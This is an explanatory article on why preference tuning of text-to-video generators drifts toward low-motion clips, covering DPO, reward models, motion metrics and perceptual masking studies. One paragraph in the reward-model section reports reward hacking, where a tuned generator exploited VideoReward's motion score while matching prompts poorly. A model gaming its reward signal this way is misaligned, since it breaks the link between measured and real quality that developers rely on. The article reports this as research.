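# Human annotators' preference for low-motion generated videos

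## How video generators are trained on human comparisons, and how motion is measured

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that produces a short clip from a written prompt. It first learns from a large collection of captioned footage. Many developers then tune it on human judgments. People choose between two clips made for the same prompt, and further training makes the generator's output more like the clips they preferred. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) argued in *DenseDPO* that this tuning reduces motion. Their explanation was that current generators make more visible errors in fast clips than in slow ones, so people who dislike distorted limbs and flicker will often pick the clip in which little happens. The group saw this loss of motion in its own first trials.

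Raters are the people who compare or score clips, and artifacts are visible generation errors. The low-motion preference is raters' tendency to choose the clip with less movement, whatever the reason. Raters may like calm footage, or they may only dislike the artifacts that tend to come with movement, and either would produce the same votes.

### From noise to video

Many current generators are diffusion models or belong to a closely related family, rectified-flow models. Both learn to undo the addition of random noise. Training starts from a real clip $x_0$ (in practice a compressed version of it, called a latent), draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

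$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean clip, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which is the direction and distance from the clip to the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities.

If a value in the clip is 0.8 and the noise value is −0.4, then at $t=0.25$ the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the true velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting 0.25 times the velocity from the mixture gives 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the original value.

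To make a new clip, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts a velocity, subtracts a small fraction of it, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps until $t$ reaches zero. The steps must be small because many clips could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the prediction is a sort of average over all of them. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but the two errors differ only by a factor that depends on $t$, so methods carry over between the two families.

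According to Wu and colleagues, the early denoising steps settle a clip's overall movement, and later steps vary the detail while leaving that movement largely unchanged. Two clips generated from the same prompt but unrelated noise can therefore have very different amounts of motion.

### From a vote to a number

A preference pair consists of two videos made for the same prompt and a label for the one that was preferred. For their baseline, Wu and colleagues collected pairs in the standard way, by taking 30,000 prompts, generating two five-second clips for each from separate random noises (an independent pair), and having raters choose. A rater who sees no clear winner, perhaps because each clip goes wrong at a different moment, records a tie. After the group removed ties, only about 10,000 of the 30,000 pairs were left.

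Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected more detailed labels. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators, paired the outputs of different generators, and obtained 182,000 labeled pairs. Raters recorded "A wins", "ties" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. Three raters judged each sample, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The guidelines for motion quality covered stability between frames, physical plausibility, and clear movement as opposed to still scenes. Clear movement can conflict with the other two criteria, and it is impossible to tell from a vote on motion quality alone which criterion decided it, and even harder to tell from an overall vote.

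Votes are also noisy, since two raters can disagree about the same pair. The usual way to get something a computer can optimize out of them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns each clip a hidden score $r$, its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

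Suppose clip A has a reward of 1.5 and clip B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Adding ten to both rewards would not change this prediction. In practice, rewards are inferred from observed wins, without any record of why a clip won. If calm clips win more often, they therefore receive higher rewards, whatever the raters' reasons.

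The plain formula doesn't allow for ties. Wu and colleagues discarded tied comparisons, while Liu and colleagues extended the formula with a parameter for how readily raters call a tie. With the value they chose, the formula gives two clips with equal rewards a two-in-three chance of a tie.

### What DPO does to the winner and the loser

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator on preference pairs without fitting the rewards first. It aims to raise the reward of the generator's clips while keeping the generator close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting state. The best generator for that aim gives each clip a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the clip's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the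 ratio of the clip's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both clips in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving only the terms that involve the two models' probabilities.

There is a snag, which is that a diffusion model offers no practical way to compute the probability of a finished clip. The version of DPO for diffusion models uses prediction error as a stand-in. As *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains, the standard bound on a diffusion model's log-likelihood is itself a weighted sum of such errors, so an improvement in error approximates an improvement in likelihood. For a clip $x$ with prompt $c$, one adds noise, lets both models predict the velocity, and takes the difference between their errors:

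$$s(x) = \lVert (\epsilon - x) - G_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert (\epsilon - x) - G_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the model in training and $G_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference. With $x^w$ for the winner and $x^l$ for the loser, the loss that training minimizes, averaged over pairs, noises and values of $t$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x^w) - s(x^l)\,]\big)\right]$$

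Wu and colleagues call $s$ the implicit reward, which is slightly misleading because $s$ is an error, so lower is better. They set $\beta$ to 500. Before training, the two models are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training lowers $s$ to −0.002 on the winner and raises it to 0.002 on the loser, the loss falls to about 0.13.

Training makes the model better than before at recovering the winner from noise and worse at recovering the loser. It becomes more likely to generate clips that resemble the winner and less likely to generate clips that resemble the loser. The update reflects every difference between the two clips. If the winner shows well-formed hands and little movement, while the loser shows six-fingered hands and dancing, the loss has no term that separates the hands from the movement.

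The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors. Values of 0.003 for the winner and 0.007 for the loser therefore give the same loss as −0.002 and 0.002, although in the first case the model has become worse at both clips. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap widened as intended while both errors rose and the images deteriorated. In a toy experiment in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the data lay on two semicircles, with the right-hand one as the winner, and DPO made the samples drift well off the curve. So a change in a generator after DPO does not by itself prove that it has learned to imitate the winners, since some of the change may come from the push away from the losers.

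### Reward models

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. It takes a prompt and a clip and returns one or more scores. Liu and colleagues built a reward model called VideoReward by training a small vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) on their 182,000 pairs. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt.

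*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more transparent model, which answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video. Each question has a weight, and the video's score is the sum of the weights of the questions the model answers with yes. The weights come from a logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of videos that people had compared. Anyone can look up whether a given answer about movement raises or lowers the score, which is hard to do with a network that outputs only a score.

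Neither model can fully replace a human rater. Liu and colleagues tested both on clips from modern generators. Excluding ties, VideoReward agreed with the human choice on overall quality in about 74% of pairs and VisionReward in about 68%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One of the two ways developers use a reward model is to label pairs. The model scores both clips, the higher-scoring clip becomes the winner, and DPO proceeds as before. Liu and colleagues relabeled their training set this way with VideoReward. Xu and colleagues added a filter that kept a pair only if one clip scored at least as high as the other on every dimension, so that a large gain on one dimension could not hide a loss on another.

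The reward model can also guide training directly, without pairs. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes clips, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring clips more likely. A simpler variant, which Liu and colleagues also tested, multiplies the ordinary training error on each clip by $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the clip's reward, so a clip with a reward of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0.

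In either use, a mistake in the reward model can reach the generator without anyone seeing the clips. The generator may also learn to exploit the mistake, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues encountered this when they let the strength of the DPO penalty, $\beta$, vary with the noise level, as a direct derivation suggests. On one set of prompts, the tuned generator beat the original on VideoReward's motion quality score 91% of the time, but on its score for matching the prompt only 28% of the time. Holding $\beta$ constant gave 81% and 68%.

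### Measuring how much a clip moves

Testing whether raters or reward models favor low motion requires a measure of motion that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the clip. The usual starting point is optical flow, which gives each pixel in a frame an arrow to where the same part of the scene appears in the next frame. Long arrows mean fast movement, but a panning camera also produces long arrows across the whole picture, even if nothing in the scene moves.

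The most common summary of these arrows is the dynamic degree from *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for video generators. VBench uses a network called RAFT to estimate the flow between consecutive frames and averages only the largest 5% of the arrows, so that a small moving object in a still landscape is not lost in the average. It then uses a threshold to classify the clip as dynamic or static. A generator's dynamic degree is the percentage of its clips classified as dynamic.

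*AnimationBench* (2026), a benchmark for animated characters, uses the same rule and gives its thresholds. It samples a clip at about 8 frames per second. A step from one sampled frame to the next counts as moving if the average of the top 5% exceeds 6 pixels for every 256 pixels of the frame's shorter side. The clip counts as dynamic if roughly a quarter of its steps are moving, which is about ten steps in a five-second clip. For a clip 480 pixels high and somewhat wider, the threshold is 11.25 pixels per step, or a little under a fifth of the picture's height per second. The share of clips that counted as dynamic ranged from 37% for HunyuanVideo to 90% for Seedance 2.0.

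Dynamic degree is easy to confuse with motion smoothness and temporal consistency, which VBench also measures. Motion smoothness is how predictable the movement is. To test it, VBench removes every other frame, has an interpolation network fill the gaps, and compares the result with the removed frames. Such networks assume that things move along simple paths over a few frames, so a steady glide scores well and a sudden jump scores badly. Temporal consistency is how stable the content stays from frame to frame, and VBench covers it with several scores. The score for the main subject is the average similarity of each frame's image features to those of the first frame and the preceding frame.

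A frozen clip, one frame repeated for five seconds, pulls these quantities apart:

| Measure | What it compares | Score of a frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Features of the subject across frames | 100% |
| Background consistency | Features of the scene across frames | 100% |
| Temporal flickering (higher means less flicker) | Pixel values in neighboring frames | 100% |
| Motion smoothness | Removed frames and their reconstructions | Close to 100% |
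| Dynamic degree | Optical flow and a threshold | Static, counts as 0 |

Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree for this reason. They had noticed that some generators produced static clips even for prompts that described movement, and that these clips gained an unfair advantage on the other scores. Among the four generators they tested, VideoCrafter had the highest dynamic degree (90%) and the lowest subject consistency (86%), while CogVideo had the lowest dynamic degree (42%) and the highest subject consistency (92%). The sample is small, and the definitions don't require this trade-off, since a person can run across the frame and keep the same face. But if only consistency and smoothness are reported, a generator that shifts toward still images will appear to be improving.

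Dynamic degree does not measure whether movement looks right, so a dancer whose legs melt can count as much as a dancer who moves normally. It is also coarse. *WBench* (2026), which uses the same kind of rule, scores each clip as either 100 or 0, so a brisk walk and a sprint may both score 100. This hardly matters for a generator's average over hundreds of prompts, but it does matter for a single preference pair. Raters can favor the slower of two clips that both count as dynamic, and only the underlying flow values would reveal this.

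## What the claim says, and what it should not be confused with

Wu and colleagues released *DenseDPO* in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. Their claim is as much about how the clips are compared as about the annotators. They wrote in the abstract that having raters compare clips generated from independent noise "biases the annotators towards low-motion clips as they often contain fewer visual artifacts". In their typical pair, one clip is nearly static but clean, and the other has the requested movement but also artifacts. As a result, nearly static clips accumulate among the preferred ones.

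Annotators could prefer low-motion videos without disliking movement. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) described the problem in *McSc* without referring to taste. They found a strong negative correlation between scores for movement and visual quality, and argued that a generator trained on overall preference would therefore drift toward still clips. Their scores came from a reward model, so the correlation may partly be an artifact of that model. A later survey, *Video Generation Models* (2026), presents Wu and colleagues' explanation as established fact.

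Raters show a low-motion preference if, when comparing two clips made for the same prompt, they choose the one with less movement more than half the time. Movement can be measured by, for example, a clip's average optical flow. The count excludes ties and pairs in which both clips move about equally. The result holds only for that set of votes, because the same people might vote the other way with another generator, other prompts or other instructions.

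Wu and colleagues use "slow-motion", "static" and "low-motion" almost interchangeably, but slow motion in the film sense, such as a sprint played at quarter speed, is a style that users sometimes request in prompts. Below, "the slower clip" means the one with less movement.

### The comparison with longer answers

Wu and colleagues liken the low-motion preference to verbosity bias, people's tendency to favor the longer of two chatbot answers. A slight bias in human votes can lead to a large change in a model's output. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. After they fitted a reward model to these votes and used it to tune a language model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared only answers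 of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. However, they attribute the effect mostly to the reward model, and DPO on human labels doesn't use one.

The other work that Wu and colleagues cite is less about people. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues mainly studied GPT-4 as a judge in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023). They found that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did, though people also favored them. In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), people favored longer answers slightly more than the language models did.

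Readers who seem to prefer longer answers may want something else that comes with length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separated the amount of information in an answer from qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. In one test, they pasted the same answer three times, which added length but no information, and GPT-4, the judge, preferred the original. It did prefer longer answers when the extra length came from more detail. Wanting detail is reasonable, and as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, users sometimes ask for it outright.

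Hu and colleagues then changed the comparison by matching each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Language models tuned with DPO still beat their untuned versions, but by a smaller margin than before. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to video by pairing clips with matched motion, but they use the pairs to collect training labels.

Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when quality is equal. The clean static clip in Wu and colleagues' example, however, has fewer errors than its rival, so it is better in that respect. A rater who picks it has shown no bias by the definition used for text, and testing for bias would require two equally clean clips.

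### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Current generators make more artifacts in clips with fast motion than in clips with slow motion.
2. Two clips generated from independent noise often differ considerably in how much they move.
3. Raters mind an artifact more than they mind missing motion.
4. The winners in the resulting pairs therefore move less, on average, than the losers.
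5. Training a generator on these pairs reduces the motion in its clips.

The premise that motion causes artifacts describes the generators of a particular period, and it could stop being true as generators change, even if the raters do not. Fast motion might also hide some errors.

Independently generated clips differ in motion because they start from unrelated noise. Of the argument's premises, this difference is the easiest for a developer to remove. If both clips in a pair move in nearly the same way, raters have no slower clip to prefer, however much they dislike artifacts.

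*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worst local artifact in a video often drives people's judgment of it. This could explain why raters mind an artifact more than missing motion, since one melting hand could outweigh four good seconds. Missing motion is probably also harder to notice. A rater can point to the moment when a hand melts, but has to keep the prompt in mind to see that a dancer isn't dancing.

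Anyone who has the clips and the votes can measure whether the clips annotators preferred have less motion than the ones they rejected. Finding that they do would not show why annotators preferred them.

Motion could also fall after training even if winners and losers moved equally, because DPO can make a generator worse at both clips in a pair. This matters because Wu and colleagues rely largely on such a fall, seen in their own first experiments and in two earlier papers by other groups, to support their claim about raters.

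### A rater who likes motion and votes for stillness

A small model with invented numbers shows how the first three premises work together. Let $m$ be the amount of motion in a clip and $a$ the amount of artifacts, each on a scale from about 0 to 1. Suppose a rater likes motion and minds artifacts twice as much. The rater's score for a clip is

$$U = m - 2a$$

Suppose also that the generator makes some artifacts in every clip and more of them as motion increases:

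$$a = 0.1 + 0.7m$$

Putting the second formula into the first gives

$$U = m - 2(0.1 + 0.7m) = -0.2 - 0.4m$$

For this rater, each unit of motion adds 1 to a clip's score, but the artifacts it brings subtract 1.4. The score falls as motion rises, so a rater who likes motion appears to prefer stillness. A slow clip with $m = 0.2$ scores −0.28, and a fast one with $m = 0.8$ scores −0.52. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 0.24 gives the slower clip a 56% chance of winning. That is about as strong as the preference for longer answers in WebGPT.

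A second rater might ignore artifacts and dislike movement, with a score of $-0.4m$. This rater scores the same two clips −0.08 and −0.32. The difference is again 0.24, so the rater again picks the slower clip 56% of the time. No number of votes on clips like these would distinguish the two raters. Their preferences differ only on clips where motion and artifacts are not linked in the usual way. If both clips have the same low level of artifacts, $a = 0.1$, the first rater picks the faster clip about 65% of the time, while the second still slightly prefers the slower one.

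A better generator also changes the first rater's votes. If artifacts rise more gently with motion, so that $a = 0.1 + 0.3m$, the score becomes

$$U = -0.2 + 0.4m$$

and the preference reverses. The faster clip now wins 56% of the time, though the rater's likes and dislikes are the same as before. For this rater the turning point is a slope of 0.5 artifacts per unit of motion. A stricter rater, with a weight of 4 on artifacts in place of 2, has a turning point of 0.25 and would still favor the slower clip from the better generator. So the low-motion preference depends on the rater and the generator together, and a change in either can create it or remove it.

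Real clips also vary around the line, and two clips with equal motion can have different amounts of artifacts. Suppose both have $m = 0.8$, one with artifacts of 0.6 and the other with 0.7. Their scores are −0.4 and −0.6. The difference of 0.2 comes entirely from the artifacts, because the motion terms cancel. They would also cancel for the rater who dislikes movement, so neither rater's choice between these clips can reflect a preference for less motion.

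### Four explanations for slow winners

Some people may enjoy calm footage. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. They repeated frames in AI-edited videos to make copies with less movement, and raters preferred the unaltered versions in 96% to 98% of votes. This is evidence against a general taste for stillness, but repeating frames can also make movement stutter, and the raters may have objected to that.

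Wu and colleagues give the same explanation as the model above, that annotators dislike artifacts that happen to accompany motion. If so, the low-motion preference should weaken as generators get better at fast motion, and may eventually reverse. We wouldn't expect this change if annotators simply liked stillness.

Rating instructions can produce votes for low-motion clips whatever the raters themselves like. Wu and colleagues assigned two people to each pair and told them to consider text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. None of these criteria directly measures how much the clip moves. A missing action should count against text alignment, but a clip with little movement has an advantage on temporal consistency. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) collected 72,000 labeled pairs from raters who were told to focus strictly on geometric distortion and visual realism, with the naturalness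 of the motion as an example. A rater who follows such instructions might vote for the slower clip even while finding it dull.

Other studies do ask raters about speed. In *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025), raters said whether the motion of the objects and the camera looked slow, normal or fast. *PhyMotion* (2026) asked whether the motion was too fast or jittery, appropriately paced for the requested action, or too slow. Three raters judged 500 clips, half from the original generator and half from a version tuned to make human movement physically plausible. The share of appropriately paced clips was almost the same for both, at 88% for the original and 87% for the tuned version. In the tuned version's clips, the share that was jittery or too fast was lower (4%, down from 10%), and the share that was too slow was higher (8%, up from 3%). Raters told only to look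 for unnatural movement might have reported the drop in jittery or overly fast clips and missed the rise in overly slow ones. Showing raters the same clips with two sets of instructions would reveal how many of the votes for slower clips come from the wording.

Finally, a generator can produce slow clips before anyone has voted on its output. In examples from *CoRe* (2026), a pretrained model given a prompt about movement draws the subject, such as a horse or a boat, but leaves it still. *Diffusion-APO* calls this static bias and describes it as a shortcut, since objects in a nearly static clip have little chance to deform or change from frame to frame.

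Generators that animate a given picture can produce too little motion for another reason. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to the network relying too heavily on the given picture when it computes the later frames, which makes them too similar to it. The paper's remedy, DyMoS, reduces the picture's influence during the first denoising steps and restores movement without retraining. Neither the problem nor the remedy involves human votes.

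Inferring anything about raters from slow winners alone is risky. If nearly all of a generator's clips are slow, the winners will be slow too, even if raters choose at random. A test of raters' preferences has to compare the winner and loser of the same pair, and a test of training's effect has to compare the same generator before and after training.

### When choosing the slower clip is a mistake

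Whether "bias" is the right word depends on what the votes are supposed to measure, and the prompt has a large say in that. The model above assumed that more motion is always welcome. A more realistic rater wants the amount that the prompt calls for. Call that amount $r$, and let the score be

$$U = -|m - r| - 2a$$

If neither clip moves more than the prompt calls for, this rater votes exactly as before, because $r$ is the same for both clips and cancels in the difference. For an energetic dance with $r = 0.8$, the slow clip from the first generator still beats the fast one 56% of the time.

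A prompt for a meditating monk calls for very little motion, say $r = 0.1$. The slow clip, with $m = 0.2$, now fits the prompt better and has fewer artifacts, so it wins about 81% of the time. Both are fair reasons to prefer it. Zhan and colleagues likewise instruct AI judges that a mostly static object isn't necessarily poor if it suits the scene. Yet by the definition given earlier, votes for the slow clip count toward a low-motion preference. In a study with equal numbers of dance and meditation prompts, the slower clip would win about 68% of the time, and much of that preference would not come from annotator error.

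Wu and colleagues' data should contain few prompts that call for little motion. They had GPT-4o keep only prompts with complex movement in the foreground, such as a skateboarder's jumps or a spinning hook kick, and reject slow-motion footage, so a vote for the slower clip is more likely to conflict with the prompt.

One example from Wu and colleagues is a popping dancer making precise isolation movements. They report that their original generator gave the dancer deformed limbs, and that after ordinary DPO the limbs were right but the dancer barely moved. Suppose a rater compares the two clips and picks the second. If the first clip shows recognizable popping with a flaw in one hand, and the rater was supposed to consider the prompt, the choice is an error relative to the prompt. If the limbs are so deformed that no dance is recognizable, both clips have failed, and preferring the clean one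 is reasonable. If the rater was asked only which clip has fewer artifacts, the answer is correct, and the developer makes the mistake by treating it as an overall preference.

The same example shows why a measure of motion isn't enough to tell whether the dancer performs the movement. Isolation means moving one part of the body while keeping the rest still, so an excellent clip of it could have a fairly low average optical flow. Someone has to watch the clip to check.

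When neither the slow clip nor the fast one has artifacts, the right choice depends more directly on the prompt. Yang and colleagues use one prompt for a slow-motion close-up of coffee beans falling into a bowl, where the slower clip could well be the correct choice. Another of their prompts describes a campfire in a snowy forest without specifying the pace, so a rater may choose either clip without being wrong. If raters kept choosing the slower clip across many such prompts, that would be good evidence that they prefer less motion, but their choices would still not be errors. For a prompt describing a skateboard jump, a slow clip is acceptable if it shows the completed jump, but not if the skateboarder never leaves the ground.

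Treating every vote for the slower clip as a mistake would introduce new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments on text in which two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer. A correction for motion that ignored the prompt could similarly penalize the video of the monk for sitting still, even though the prompt calls for stillness.

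## Whether fast motion creates artifacts, reveals them or hides them

Wu and colleagues' argument depends on generators making more artifacts in fast clips than in slow ones. This is easily confused with the claim that fast motion exposes more artifacts, which could mean that the errors are there at any speed and viewers notice more of them when things move.

To keep the two apart, let $E(m)$ be the average number of artifacts in a clip with motion $m$, and $p(m)$ the share of them that a rater notices. The number noticed is

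$$N(m) = E(m)\,p(m)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow clips contain one artifact and fast clips three, and that raters notice 90% of the artifacts in slow clips but only 60% in fast ones. They would notice an average of 0.9 artifacts in a slow clip and 1.8 in a fast one. They would notice the same numbers if slow and fast clips both contained two artifacts and movement raised the share noticed from 45% to 90%. We couldn't tell these cases apart from their votes, since raters can only vote on what they notice. The artifacts in the earlier model of a rater's score are therefore the noticed ones, $N$, not all those present, $E$. The remedies differ, because a generator that handles fast motion better reduces $E$ but doesn't change the share noticed, $p$.

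### What generators get wrong

*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) measured how quality scores changed with motion in the generators of its time. The study used about 800 prompts, spread evenly over five grades of motion from nearly static to extremely fast. Each clip's motion score combined optical flow with six other measures of change, weighted to fit human ratings of how much the clips moved. Four quality scores fell as motion rose, with correlations from −0.52 for naturalness to −0.89 for subject consistency.

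Three of the four scores (subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness) are poor measures of errors, because a frozen clip does best on them. The fourth, naturalness, is more informative. The AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro graded each clip's naturalness on a five-level scale, checking for faults such as a dog with the wrong number of legs. Six people also graded naturalness, and their grades agreed fairly well with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.79).

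Even so, the link between naturalness and speed is weaker than the correlation of 0.52 suggests, because that figure pools the generators. Within single generators, the correlation averaged 0.43 in magnitude, so part of the pooled figure may reflect differences between generators. The prompts for fast clips also describe harder scenes. One describes a volcanic eruption engulfing a tropical island, while a prompt for a static clip describes three business people looking at the camera. A generator might produce a less natural video of the eruption than of the business people at any speed.

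The study also found that clips from GEN-2, Pika and VideoCrafter2, all highly ranked generators at the time, clustered at the low end of the motion scale. All three scored zero for quality in the top third of the scale because they made practically no clips that fast, and the scoring rule counts an empty range as zero. When a generator avoids fast motion, there is little evidence of how badly it would handle it.

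Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the generator's role in artifacts. Their method, which a later section explains, starts from a partly noised real video instead of pure noise, and less noise means more guidance from the real clip. In their examples, slow scenes came out clean with little guidance, while scenes with difficult motion needed more. With enough guidance, the fast clips were still fast and no longer had visible artifacts. These few examples suggest that fast motion doesn't make a clip look wrong unless the generator also makes mistakes.

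Zhan and colleagues provide a larger comparison with real footage, using recent generators. They collected real videos dominated by one moving object, had an AI model describe each video, and used the checked descriptions as prompts for nine generators. Of the 21 trained raters, three judged each clip, scoring the moving object from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. Object consistency means that it keeps its identity and structure, motion continuity that it moves without jumps or jitter, and physical plausibility that it moves as forces would make it move. When raters saw a fault, they chose one or more causes from a list of 12. On 166 prompts selected for difficulty, the average scores included these:

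| Source of the clips | Object consistency | Motion continuity | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.81 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 3.08 |
| Sora 2 | 3.79 | 4.11 | 3.51 |
| Wan 2.6 | 3.58 | 3.75 | 2.46 |
| Wan 2.2 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.36 |
| LongCat-Video | 1.34 | 2.24 | 1.82 |

The raters found little wrong with real footage of the same kinds of events, so they weren't simply treating movement as a fault. The large differences between generators given the same prompts also suggest that the errors came from the generators. However, the scores aren't adjusted for how much the object moved in each generator's clips, so a generator could have scored higher by moving it less.

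The most common fault of object consistency was the deformation of people or objects "caused by fast motion". Raters can't know that speed was the cause, though. They can see an arm lose its shape during a fast swing, but not whether it would have kept its shape at half the speed. Testing this would require generating the same action at several speeds and counting the errors at each.

Other common faults in these clips have less to do with speed. Objects often moved stiffly, and some moved without a cause, like a skateboard that started moving with no visible push. Physical plausibility was the weakest dimension for all four proprietary generators, including Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0. A nearly static clip avoids these errors too, so it may have an advantage even over clips of moderate speed, and that advantage may remain after generators stop producing melting limbs.

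In an older collection of artifact labels, the number of artifacts varied by generator. *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers 16,356 clips from Sora, Pika and VideoCrafter2. Crowd workers boxed and described each artifact and assigned it to a category such as shape, motion or physics. From the published averages, they reported about 0.9 artifacts per clip for Sora and about 1.1 for the other two. Sora's clips were also longer, at five seconds against an average of roughly 2.3. Pika and VideoCrafter2 were among the generators whose clips clustered at low motion in the 2024 study, but their clips evidently still had artifacts. *GeneVA* compares clips by topic and generator, not by amount of motion, so its averages can't show whether a given generator does worse when motion is faster.

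### What movement hides

Vision research gives reason to expect that viewers notice a smaller share of errors in fast clips. In *Motion Silences Awareness of Visual Change*, Suchow and Alvarez (2011) found that objects changing in color, brightness, size or shape appear to stop changing when they move. This effect, which they called silencing, persisted even when observers paid attention to the objects and knew they were changing. In their experiments, a field of dots alternated between standing still and rotating, and observers adjusted the rate of change in the still display until it matched what they saw in the moving one. The faster the dots rotated, the more observers underestimated the rate of change.

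A later experiment measured how fast movement has to be to hide a change. In *Attention moderates the motion silencing effect for dynamic orientation changes*, Haase, Rich and colleagues (2024) showed people a ring of 16 small striped patches while they looked at the center. Half of the patches turned on the spot, all in the same direction, and people had to say which. They were almost always right when the ring stood still, and did worse as it rotated faster. At about 80 degrees per second they were right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfect performance.

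In a second experiment with 36 people, a line pointed to where one of the patches would appear. Accuracy fell to 75% at a ring speed of 78.5 degrees per second when the line pointed to a patch that would turn, 67.3 with no useful hint, and 55.6 when it pointed to a patch that wouldn't turn. Knowing where to look reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

In *Motion silencing of flicker distortions on naturalistic videos*, Choi, Cormack and Bovik (2015) found an effect in ordinary footage similar to the one seen with striped patches. They used six scenes, including a baseball player running after a hit, a BMX rider and a tractor turning in a field, and made each one flicker by switching between high and low compression quality several times a second. The 43 viewers followed the moving object with their eyes, as an eye tracker confirmed, and used a slider to rate continuously how visible the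 flicker was.

The flicker became less visible as the object sped up. In the baseball scene, the correlation between speed and visibility was between −0.84 and −0.94, depending on the strength and rate of the flicker. The effect was largest when the flicker was strong. The tractor's slow, gradual movement made little difference to how visible the flicker was.

The visibility of flicker dropped sharply at an average speed of about 10 pixels per frame. At 30 frames per second and a picture height of 720 pixels, that is about 42% of the picture's height per second, more than twice the speed at which *AnimationBench* counts a step as moving. The two measures of speed aren't identical, but a clip can probably count as dynamic and still move too slowly to hide much flicker.

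Studies disagree somewhat about when silencing occurs. Haase and colleagues say that it occurs only in peripheral vision, and they excluded people who looked away from the center too often. But Choi and colleagues' viewers were looking straight at the object. A companion study, *Eccentricity Effect of Motion Silencing on Naturalistic Videos* (Choi, Cormack and Bovik, 2015), reports that either distance from the point of gaze or fast, coherent motion can make flicker less visible. The results for natural video seem the better guide to what raters notice when they follow a dancer across the screen.

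### Flicker compared with deformed limbs

None of this shows that movement hides a malformed hand, because flicker is a rapid fluctuation, while a hand with six fingers can stay wrong for seconds. The closest test of whether this difference matters is in Hoang, Nguyen and Cosman's *Perceptual Characterization of Scan-induced Artifacts in Dynamic 3D Meshes* (2026). They took eight 3D recordings of moving people and added jitter, which made the body's surface tremble, and holes, which removed parts of it. Each kind of damage had five levels of severity and appeared both alone and in combination with the other, for a total of 280 clips. The 46 viewers rated how annoying each kind of damage was, from imperceptible to very annoying.

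At the same severity, viewers found jitter less annoying in the faster recordings, and the difference grew as the jitter got worse. Holes showed no comparable effect. Hoang and colleagues' explanation is that movement tends to mask rapid, fine-grained fluctuations, while a missing part leaves a large, persistent gap that stays visible when the body moves. Speed varied only between the eight recordings, not within them, so something else about the fast ones might have contributed.

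If generated video behaves the same way, fast motion should hide shimmering textures and slight trembling, but leave a missing forearm or a torso bent the wrong way about as noticeable as before. Many generation errors fall between these two kinds. In Zhan and colleagues' clips, object-consistency errors often lasted only a few frames. A hand that loses a finger for a tenth of a second has a structural error, but the error is also a brief change in a moving object, which silencing makes hard to see, so I would not expect one rule to cover both this hand and the missing forearm.

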